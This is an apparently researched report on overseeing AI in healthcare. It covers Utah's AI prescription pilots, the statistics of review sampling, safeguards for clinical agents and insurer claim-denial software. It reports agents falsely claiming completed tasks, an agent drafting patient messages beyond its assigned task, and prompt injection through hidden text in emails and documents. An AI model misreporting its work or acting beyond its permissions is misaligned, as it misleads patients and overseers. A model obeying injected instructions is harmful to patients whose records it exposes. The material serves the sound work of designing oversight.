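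The office proposed stronger conditions for some drugs. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. Doctronic would need a blood test from patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, within 30 days of the first refill. The software could never renew a short course of steroids on its own.

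The memorandum also deals with Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the limit to renewals under the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms and stronger requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

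TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, also warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown the system is safe.

### Acne prescriptions and other new pilots

In October 2026, Utah let AI start treatments as well as renew them. Nolla Health's acne app is only for adults with mild to moderate acne. According to the office's FAQ, the app must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne or have a known reason to avoid the drugs. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds a weakened immune system to the exclusions. Patients can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a doctor at any hour.

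For the first 100 patients, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve each prescription. To move to weekly review, the app must have an agreement rate of at least 95 per cent and have missed no "hard stops", such as a pregnancy. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After 500 patients, physicians check at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

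HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the medical board before starting, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This addresses one of the board's complaints about Doctronic and makes the reviews less dependent on the company.

Another company, Legion Health, has an agreement to renew psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's software can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics and must escalate any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The three schedules look similar but have different conditions for advancing.

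| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Renewing drugs for many chronic conditions | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Starting acne creams and gels |
| Approval before action | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
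| Sampling review | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement rate required | No number in the agreement | Over 98% before action, over 99% afterwards | At least 95% to leave the approval stage |

Utah has also allowed August AI to work on refills for chronic conditions and Expect Fitness to offer exercises and symptom screening for pelvic floor problems. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. About 40 more proposals await assessment, according to the state's slides.

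### What an agreement rate can show

Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement rate would fail the tests Utah set for Legion and Nolla. Counting a second doctor's approval as agreement raises the rate to 97 per cent, which would pass Nolla's test but still fail Legion's. A regulator therefore has to define agreement before the pilot starts. Otherwise, a company could reach the target by asking another doctor.

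Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was correct. The reviewing doctor usually sees only what the software has gathered. If neither has the information that a patient's kidneys are failing, both will approve the renewal, and the error will count as agreement. Seeing the software's recommendation first may also influence the doctor to approve. When she disagrees, the software may still be right.

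An agreement rate between software and doctors means little unless we know how often doctors agree with each other. If two doctors independently review the same requests and agree on 91 per cent of them, software that agrees with each doctor on 91 per cent is about as close to them as they are to each other. If the doctors agree on 99 per cent, the same software disagrees with each of them nine times as often as they disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but the slides give no figure for either rate.

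The doctors in such a test should decide before they see the software's recommendation, and they should review a random sample of all requests. In the pilot, the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the results can't show how often two doctors would disagree in general.

Doctronic's software and the doctors agreed on about 85 per cent of all requests, if justified escalations count as agreement. The doctors would have renewed about 74 per cent, assuming they would have renewed the cases they thought the software had escalated too cautiously. If the software had chosen at random which 72 per cent of requests to renew, it would still have agreed with the doctors on about 61 per cent. So it was clearly separating easier cases from harder ones, though less well than the 91 per cent figure might suggest.

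To find errors that the software and doctors share, the state would need information that neither had. It could take 200 approved renewals, obtain the patients' full records and recent laboratory results, and ask other physicians whether they would still renew. If they refused 10, then 5 per cent of the sampled approvals would be errors that the agreement rate does not measure.

### How little 250 clean cases prove

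Even if reviewers recognised every serious error, the early phases would be too small to rule out a dangerous error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no serious error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. As a rule of thumb, that chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, which is 1.2 per cent for 250 cases.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
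| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (Nolla's approval stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic's original Phase One) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rates in the table are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But to show that serious errors affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals, a company would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding one. At 1,000 renewals a month, that would take two and a half years if every renewal were reviewed, or 25 years with a 10 per cent sample.

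If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the limits double. Finding none in 250 cases would then be compatible with a rate as high as 2.4 per cent.

A review requirement set as a total can also cover very few of the riskiest prescriptions. Suppose 2 per cent of requests are for blood thinners. The first 250 would include about five of them, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent. Utah's change to 250 prescriptions per medication group solves much of this problem. With nine groups, for example, doctors would approve 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. A rare drug can still get little review if its group is made up mostly of common ones.

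Nolla's 100 patients would be far too few for blood thinners, but they are easier to defend for acne creams, whose worst likely reactions are redness, dryness and peeling. The evidence that the service is safe then comes mainly from what doctors already know about the creams. The company's medical adviser also says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim of over 96 per cent agreement with doctors. Those tests may show that the app scores acne well, but not whether patients answer its questions accurately or use the creams safely.

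### What a monthly sample misses

Once a pilot reaches sampling review, most errors will pass without a doctor seeing them. If a month's 1,000 renewals include five dangerous ones, a random 10 per cent sample has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. With the 5 per cent sample that Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance is about 77 per cent. Doctors would need to sample about 45 per cent of renewals to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous one.

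The doctor must also recognise the error. If she reads a 10 per cent sample of the files and catches only 40 per cent of the errors in them, she has a 4 per cent chance of catching each dangerous renewal and about an 82 per cent chance of missing all five.

Sampling is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If a software update causes 50 bad renewals in a month, a 10 per cent sample will almost certainly include at least one of them.

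A service can find more errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners. Doctors could review all 50, plus a random 50 of the other 950. If four of the five dangerous renewals involve blood thinners, the doctors will see all four. They still need the random cases to learn whether the list of risky drugs is incomplete.

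Doctors should also sample escalations and rejected requests. A patient who can't renew her blood-pressure tablets may stop taking them, and a review of successful renewals would never include her.

### When to bring back the doctor

Utah's rules for Nolla require the company to tell regulators within 24 hours if a patient suffers a severe adverse event or if there is a data breach or critical system failure. The company must then stop prescribing autonomously and return to full physician review.

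This works only if the company finds out about the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient with a bleeding stomach will go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic. Nolla's weekly check-ins give it a better chance of hearing about problems. A renewal service could send every patient a short questionnaire after two weeks and, with patients' permission, ask hospitals about emergency admissions.

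Doctors should resume approving every case in a medication group, without any statistical test, if the software renews a forbidden drug, misses a hard stop, or harms a patient through a decision that a careful doctor would have stopped. They should continue until someone has found the cause. One forbidden renewal or missed hard stop in a 10 per cent sample suggests about ten in all, so the company should also search the cases that nobody reviewed.

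If a company changes the model, lowers the threshold for recommending renewal or adds drugs to the list, doctors should also go back to approving the affected cases before the system acts. Otherwise, the company could qualify for less review with a cautious version and then switch to a less cautious one. It could shorten the renewed review by running both versions on past requests and sending doctors only the cases where the results differ.

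Detecting gradual decline requires a numerical limit agreed in advance. Suppose doctors review 100 cases a month and normally disagree with 9. They will disagree with 15 or more by chance alone in about 3 months out of 100. If the true rate of disagreement doubles to 18 per cent, they will reach 15 in about 4 months out of 5. A limit of 15 would therefore catch most large declines quickly, with a false alarm roughly every two and a half years. The company should face the same scrutiny if escalations suddenly fall from 28 to 15 per cent, because the software may have stopped recognising difficult cases.

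Returning to review of every case also requires more doctors. At three minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 renewals a month takes 50 hours of doctors' time, while reviewing a 10 per cent sample takes five. The agreement should therefore require the company to keep enough doctors on call, or to stop accepting requests until it has found them.

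## Supervising agents that carry out many steps

A prescription renewal ends in one decision, which a doctor can approve in advance or review later. An agent that arranges a referral makes many smaller decisions, such as which results to read, which tests to order and what to tell the patient. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines such systems partly by the fact that they act far more often than humans check them. A hospital therefore has to choose which actions to check.

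### Small errors and large volumes

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to complete a task and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If errors at different steps are unrelated, it gets all ten right in about 90 per cent of tasks (0.99¹⁰). At 95 per cent per step, that falls to about 60 per cent. The last column of the table uses 27 steps, the average number in a test of agents described below.

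| Reliability of each step | 5 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 27 steps all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

Errors are often related. If a few confusing records cause most of the mistakes, the mistakes are concentrated in the same tasks, and more of the other tasks succeed than the table suggests. But one early error can also make every later step wrong. An agent that reads an outdated kidney test may order, explain and book what would suit a patient with healthy kidneys, and a reviewer who sees only the booking will find nothing wrong.

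Agents can also complete more tasks than clinicians have time to review. If an agent completes 400 tasks a day and a clinician spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 13 hours and 20 minutes, nearly two clinicians' working days. Two minutes is also only enough time to look at the result. Checking ten steps per task, at 30 seconds a step, would bring the total to over 33 hours.

If 90 per cent of the 400 tasks succeed, 40 contain an error. If reviewers miss two thirds of those errors, as physicians did in Biro's study of patient messages, about 27 a day remain. The hospital can make better use of the same clinicians' time by having them review only actions that are hard to undo. If 120 of the tasks include an order for a test, approving those orders takes four hours and leaves the clinicians time to read the evidence.

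*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that evaluations measure the burden of clinician review. Otherwise, an agent that saves clerks 20 hours but requires 13 hours of review by clinicians will look like a clear success.

### How agents perform on clinical records

*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests agents in a virtual health record, with tasks such as looking up a patient's potassium level or ordering a referral. Most of its 300 tasks need only one action. In a later version with better instructions, memory and tools, an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 91 per cent of them, according to *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

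Agents do much worse on longer tasks. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real cases in which family doctors asked specialists for advice. The agent has to search a patient's record, interpret the findings, place orders and write a note, making an average of 27 requests to the record system per task. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46 per cent of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32 per cent.

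These scores depend on a strict standard. Tasks have between six and seven checkpoints on average, and an agent that omits one detail of a monitoring plan can fail the whole task. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that completed 46 per cent of tasks would be passing each checkpoint about 89 per cent of the time. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The kinds of failure are more useful than the scores for designing oversight. The two leading models' reasoning errors were usually omissions, such as a missing dose or safety warning, and seldom plainly wrong conclusions. When the models failed to act, they had usually written the correct action in the note without placing the order. A doctor reading such a note would think the patient was about to have a test that had not been ordered.

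Liu and colleagues also ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts in 28 per cent of tasks and failed on all three in about 43 per cent. Results were mixed in the remaining 29 per cent, so a hospital that tested the agent once on those tasks would have learned little about how it would perform on later attempts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this inconsistency by giving agents the same task five times and comparing the orders. They used two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. With the larger model, at a setting that allows some randomness, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 26 of those tasks it sometimes placed no order, and in 28 it changed a code, a dose or the substance to be tested. The smaller model's orders, at a setting with almost no randomness, varied in 3 of 20 tasks. The researchers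 caution that these rates don't apply to other models, but a hospital can easily repeat the test on any agent it plans to buy.

An agent can make errors in reading long patient records even when it takes no action. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an agent's answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, with the consensus of experts. The agent made errors in 12.2 per cent of 469 answers, while experts disagreed with one another on 13.6 per cent. But the agent's errors were more serious on average, and 33 of its answers (7 per cent) contained a clinically significant error.

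The record may also be wrong. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes already in use. Errors about allergies and medicines were the most common, followed by errors about the patient's identity. One patient introduced himself as John Smith, and the scribe described him as "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes had no access to patient records, and a scribe with access might avoid that mistake. An agent that relies on such a note will carry the error into every order it bases on the note.

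### One referral, step by step

Suppose a 66-year-old man has blood in his urine, and his family doctor refers him to a urologist. The clinic asks for a kidney blood test from the last three months, a urine culture and a CT scan with contrast dye, which can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. His record contains a normal kidney test from two months ago. It also contains a scanned letter that the agent can't read, in which another hospital reports a much worse result from last week.

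Without restrictions, the agent would take the normal result, order the culture and the scan, tell the man to come on Thursday, and book the urologist for the following week. The table shows a safer arrangement.

| Step | What the agent may do | Human approval | What the log records | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the record | Read this patient's results, letters, medicines and allergies until the referral closes | None | Each item it opened, with the date, and each item it couldn't read | Nothing to undo |
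| Find missing tests | Draft a list | Together with the orders | Which result met each of the clinic's requirements | Correct the list |
| Order the tests | Draft the orders | A clinician approves each one | Her name, the evidence she saw and the record system's confirmation | Cancel before the test; afterwards, check for harm and treat it |
| Message the patient | Send dates, places and standard instructions, and draft anything else | A clinician approves any other medical content | The exact text and whether it arrived | Send a correction and telephone |
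| Book the urologist | Book a slot the patient has accepted, within the clinic's time limit | Only if no slot is free in time | The slots offered, accepted and booked | Rebook, and keep the old slot until then |

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of a governance handbook for academic medical centres, requires a clinician to approve every order and every message to a patient that an agent drafts. A hospital could reasonably make an exception for messages about appointment details, where the wording is fixed and a mistake is fairly easy to correct.

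The approval protects the man only if the clinician sees the right information. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) concludes that a reviewer needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action and any unresolved uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. Here the uncertainty is the unread letter. If her screen shows "kidney function normal", she will probably approve the scan. If it shows the result, its date and "one letter from last week not read", she can open the letter in a few seconds.

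The order of the steps also matters. The agent should message the man only after the clinician has approved the scan, or he may arrange a day off work for a test that she then cancels. It should also recheck the record just before ordering the scan, because someone may have added a result while the request was waiting for her approval.

Agents make mistakes even in tasks that seem simple, such as booking appointments. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, some agents running on Claude models told the patient that an appointment was on 2 July when they had booked it for 3 July. Others put patients who had asked for a telephone call in a queue for a video call. A hospital can prevent the date error by having ordinary software copy the date from the booking system into a fixed message, so the agent never writes it.

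### Logging actions and undoing them

An agent's own account of its work is not a sufficient log. The weaker agents in *PatientAgentBench* sometimes claimed to have completed tasks they had not, so a patient might believe a refill was on its way when it wasn't. In the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the test environment returned success messages for agents' orders without carrying them out. When the researchers sent some of those orders to a real record server, it rejected the ones addressed to the wrong part of the system.

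The log should therefore come from the systems that carry out the actions. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) recommends that it show what data the agent used, which tools it called with which settings, and who approved the final action. FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health records, already has formats for this. With such a log, a simple program can compare the orders the agent reported each day with those in the record and list the differences for staff.

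Hospitals should also test what an agent does when one of its tools fails. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) disrupts an agent's tools, then checks both its answer and the state of the record afterwards. It also tests a software layer designed to recover from these failures, but concludes that the results don't show the layer is ready to authorise clinical actions without human oversight.

Undoing one step usually means undoing others. If somebody reads the letter on Wednesday and cancels the man's scan, he will still turn up on Thursday and the urologist will see him without the images, unless the software also sends a correction. Each log entry should therefore identify the earlier steps it relied on, so that staff can find everything that followed from the misread kidney test. If the man has already had the dye, software cannot reverse that, and he needs a telephone call and another blood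 test.

The hospital also needs a way to stop the agent altogether. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, the hospital should decide in advance when the agent pauses automatically, who may pause it manually, how staff will work while it is paused and how often to test the pause mechanism. Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring how often clinicians override the agent and looking for abnormal patterns in its actions. Frequent overrides or abnormal patterns could trigger a pause.

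The hardest part of pausing an agent may be doing its work without it. If the agent handles 400 tasks a day and each takes ten minutes by hand, staff need about 67 hours a day to replace it, or roughly nine people. They must also have a list of the tasks the agent left half-finished, since some patients will have a test ordered but no message telling them about it.

### Agents in hospital records

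By April 2026, hospitals were using several kinds of agent, according to the same handbook chapter. Some submit requests to insurers. Others sort patients' messages and, in some configurations, answer them. A feature of Epic, a widely used record system, gathers clinical data and fills in sets of orders in advance. The chapter gives no results for any of these products, so it is not evidence that they work well.

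Hospitals also run their own systems. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines a tool that searches patients' records and summarises what it finds. Duke Health funded the study without money from industry, but it was still evaluating its own project. In Japan, *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on a university hospital's own computers.

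A search tool can influence a doctor's orders even though it doesn't place any. A doctor who asks for a summary before an appointment may not look for a result that the summary leaves out. The hospital can check a sample of summaries against the full records, paying particular attention to omissions.

Running the software in-house keeps patients' data in the hospital, but it may limit the choice of model. The small models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested passed at most about 31 per cent of attempts on the benchmark. A hospital may have to choose between a weaker model it controls fully and a stronger one that an outside company can change.

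### Agents on the telephone

The telephone programme with the strongest study design uses fairly old-fashioned technology. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* reports a randomised trial in which patients received seven automated contacts over six months. The software recognised their spoken answers and followed a decision tree to choose what to say next. If three calls failed to reach a patient, it sent a survey link.

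In *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management*, certain patients' answers triggered an alert to the study team, who then decided what to do. Rule-based escalation like this is easy to test because the hospital can list every answer that should raise an alert. It also makes the workload predictable. If the software calls 2,000 patients and 5 per cent trigger an alert, staff have 100 alerts to deal with, which takes over eight hours at five minutes each. The hospital should therefore spread the calls out and make them only when someone is available to respond.

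The trial also shows a weakness of purchased systems. The investigators couldn't get details of the AI models because the software was proprietary and another company had acquired the supplier. They could still measure what happened to patients, but a hospital in the same position would struggle to find out why the software had misunderstood someone. A purchase contract should guarantee access to recordings, transcripts and technical details, even if another company buys the supplier.

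Newer voice agents use language models to compose their own sentences. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, expect these agents to extend clinicians' reach but acknowledge that technical and practical problems remain. Evidence from the older calls doesn't transfer directly, because those calls followed decision trees and used only sentences their designers had written. A hospital using a generative agent must also check for advice that nobody approved.

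*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* examines a more recent platform at the Espinosa Neuroscience Institute. It compares the three months before the practice introduced the AI in March 2026 with roughly the three months after. The study presents the nearly equal periods as a way to reduce seasonal effects, but one is mostly winter and the other is spring. There was no comparison practice, so changes in staffing or demand could also explain any improvement.

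### Agents that ask for help

An agent that detected its own likely mistakes could save most of the clinicians' reviewing time. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes software that measures its uncertainty, checks whether its answer fits the context and looks for ethical problems. When it finds a problem, it hands the case to a human. So far the proposal consists of a design and some mathematics, and Roy describes testing it in clinical practice as the next step.

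The agent in the referral example might well pass all these checks. It found a recent, normal kidney test, so there was no obvious reason for uncertainty. The man would be better protected by a simple rule that the agent must hand over the case whenever the file contains a recent document it can't read.

Running the same task twice and escalating when the orders differ would avoid relying on the agent's self-assessment. This would probably catch many errors by the small models in Bellibatlu's study, but it would work less well for an agent that repeats its mistakes. GPT-5.5 failed about 43 per cent of the PhysicianBench tasks on every attempt, and if it made the same mistake each time, comparing the runs would not reveal it.

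The number of tasks an agent escalates is a poor measure of whether it escalates the right ones. Suppose 40 of 400 tasks need a human and the agent hands over 60, including 25 of the 40. It has missed 15 tasks that needed a human and given staff 35 it could have finished. Another agent could also hand over 60 but include all 40. To tell the two agents apart, the hospital has to check a sample of the tasks each one completed alone. It can also plant test files that should make any agent stop, such as one with two different dates of birth for the same patient.

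### A second AI that checks the first

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents check a case in up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasons, and indicates whether to escalate the case. If any agent in a tier requests escalation, the next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent combines the opinions, and the system can also request human input.

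The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. On the Medical Triage benchmark, it scored 62.0 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the next best method and 53.2 per cent for the same language model used alone. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy on triage cases from 40 to 60 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence about patient safety than the benchmarks' names suggest. The Medical Triage benchmark tests whether the AI's choices in allocating scarce resources match a specified ethical attitude, not whether it recognises who is seriously ill. On another benchmark, an AI judged whether the answers were appropriate. Kim and colleagues tested the system on written questions and images, so the results don't show how it would handle an agent working in a live patient record.

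In the main comparison, every tier also used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with different instructions, so the "specialist" may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the "nurse". Kim and colleagues did test agents that fail in the same direction, by telling some of them to underrate risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as they added more of these agents, though it fell less than in two competing systems. Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, probably because the higher tiers see only what it passes on. It may therefore be a mistake for a hospital to save money by using its weakest model for the first check.

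*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) comes closer to supervising an agent. It plants faults in records of agents' work and measures how well AI judges can tell the faulty runs from sound ones, where a score of 0 means they can't. The judges scored 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 to 0.74 on missing steps and misused clinical evidence. The kidney test in the referral example belongs to this harder group.

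In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that the researchers examined, the judge had detected that a reported value contradicted the health record but still passed the work. A hospital could guard against this by having the judge list contradictions and using a fixed rule to send any work with a contradiction to a human.

The benefit of a supervising AI depends on how many errors it shares with the agent it checks. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 400 tasks wrong and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of those errors, leaving 8. But if 10 of the 40 errors come from something that misleads both systems, such as a wrong allergy in a scribe's note, the supervisor catches none of those 10. It catches 80 per cent of the other 30, or 24, so 16 errors remain. A second supervisor with the same weakness would still leave about 11.

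Passing hard cases to a human reduces the workload but doesn't catch the ten shared errors, because neither AI flags them as hard. If the supervisor also flags 5 per cent of the 360 correct tasks, a clinician has 42 cases to examine, which takes three and a half hours at five minutes each. The hospital can use some of the time saved to check tasks that both systems passed against information that neither had, for example by telephoning the patient. A random sample of 20 of those tasks a day would contain about one error on average, so clinicians should discover the shared allergy problem within a few weeks.

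### The American programme for supervisory AI

In September 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, named the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme. The teams are to build agents that support patients with heart failure around the clock. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agents should be able to change appointments, medicines, diet and exercise on their own. ARPA-H acknowledges on the same page that there is no clear way yet to ensure such agents work safely and effectively at scale.

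Stanford University will build a supervisory AI to monitor the agents once they are in use. It will look for unusual outputs, apply fixed rules and use a more powerful auditing agent that gives its reasons for each claim it examines. The stages run in order of increasing computing power, which should keep costs down, but an ordinary-looking error could pass the early stages, as in the tiered system.

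ARPA-H has announced awards but no results, so nobody can yet say how many errors the supervisor will catch. Having a separate team build the supervisor reduces the risk that it shares a design mistake with the agent, but does not help if both read the same incorrect note.

The programme includes sources of independent evidence. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems' technical performance and clinical outcomes. Kaiser Permanente plans to run the agents in shadow mode, in which the software makes decisions that nobody acts on while clinicians treat patients as usual, and then to run randomised trials. Shadow mode is a good opportunity to find errors that both AIs make, provided the clinicians decide without seeing either AI's recommendation.

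### Limits on what the agent can do

Permissions can protect patients even when every AI involved is wrong. With a framework called SMART on FHIR, a hospital can let an agent read particular kinds of data about particular patients for a limited time. The referral agent needs to read allergy records but not to change them. If it doesn't have permission to change them, it can't delete one by mistake.

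Narrow permissions also prevent an agent from trying to help in ways nobody wanted. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent assigned to sort messages that decides a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient. The chapter warns that many suppliers ask for broad access because it makes installation easier, and advises hospitals to negotiate the minimum access before they buy.

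Deliberate attacks are another reason for strict limits. Language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from other text, so an agent may obey a sentence hidden in an email or a document. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 1,054 such attacks, in which about one in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model. A supervising AI that reads the same document might be misled too. But an agent that has no tool for sending records outside the hospital can't send them, even if it is misled.

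An agent with permission to place a certain kind of order can still place a wrong one, so two of the ADVOCATE teams add fixed clinical rules. Updoc plans to have a rules system written by clinicians check every action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. Atman Health (2026) says its language model will interpret records and talk to patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions. According to the company, the engine records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation so that a cardiologist can inspect them.

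A fixed engine gives the same answer whenever it receives the same information, which would solve much of the inconsistency that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. But Atman's engine appears to depend on a language model to interpret the records. If the model extracts an old potassium result, the engine may apply the correct rule to it and recommend a dangerous dose with a clear explanation. Atman plans a shadow-mode study at one centre before it applies for FDA authorisation, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). That study should compare the engine's recommendations with those of cardiologists and also check the values the model extracts against the original records.

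## Overseeing AI in insurance approvals and denials

Insurers also use AI to help decide whether to pay for a patient's care, and a wrong decision can delay treatment, just as a clinical error can. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, had severe back pain in early 2026 and couldn't walk, so his clinic prescribed a steroid injection. Three weeks later, a company that screens requests for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, refused it. Approval took another four weeks, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

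Patients rarely see this kind of software at work. Insurers may give a reason in a refusal letter, but they don't usually tell the patient whether a program recommended the refusal or how long a clinician looked at the file. The reviewer also works for the insurer, which saves money when she refuses and keeps it after a faulty denial unless somebody challenges the decision. A hospital doctor who approves a faulty AI draft, by contrast, harms her own patient, who may come back to complain.

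### From the clinic's request to the insurer's answer

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Suppose a woman with back pain needs an injection, and her insurer covers it only after six weeks of physiotherapy. AI can be used at nearly every step between her doctor's order and the insurer's decision.

| Step | What AI can do | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
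| The clinic prepares the request | Look up the insurer's rules, gather the notes and draft the request | It leaves out the physiotherapy, or claims six weeks when she had four |
| The insurer checks the paperwork | Confirm her identity and coverage, and look for missing documents | It rejects the request over a billing number |
| The insurer applies its medical criteria | Compare her record with the rules, then approve the request or flag it | It can't read the physiotherapist's scanned letter |
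| A clinician decides on flagged requests | Summarise the file and draft the reasons for a denial | She signs without opening the file |
| The clinic challenges a denial | Draft the appeal for the clinic, or sort appeals for the insurer | The insurer's software repeats its first mistake |

The hospital agents described in the previous section already submit such requests. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, UnitedHealth subsidiaries have filed patents for software that would write requests, approve or deny them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. These patents don't show that anyone uses the software.

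When the clinic and the insurer both use AI, each program may end up responding mainly to the other's text. If the clinic's agent learns that "six weeks of physiotherapy" wins approval, it may include the phrase in requests for patients who haven't had it. The insurer may then demand more paperwork from everyone. A clinic can reduce this risk by making the agent attach a dated record for each statement and having a clinician approve the request before it goes out. The insurer needs someone who can call the doctor when the documents don't settle the matter.

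### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, a large US insurer, used a program called PxDx that flagged claims for treatments that weren't on its list of acceptable ones for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). The patients had already received the care, so a denial left them with an unexpected bill.

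ProPublica, which uncovered the practice, reported from company documents that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours of work. According to later ProPublica reporting, republished by PNHP, Cigna's target for a prior authorization was four minutes. At that rate, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor recalled that colleagues complained they couldn't do the job well even in four minutes.

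Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna defended PxDx as a standard review similar to other insurers'. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company also called the resulting lawsuit "baseless" and told reporters that only a small subset of services goes through the program. A quick denial could be defensible if a test is never useful for the diagnosis on the claim, but a doctor has to open the file to find out whether the clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code or the patient has a second illness that justifies the test.

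Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that state law required it to examine each claim individually. In March 2025, a judge let part of the case proceed but found that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, though they could try to amend that claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. A third plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the court filing *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The filing still refers to a "putative class", meaning that the judge hasn't yet allowed them to sue on behalf of other patients.

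### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict lawsuit

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns patients who needed care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements.

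The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

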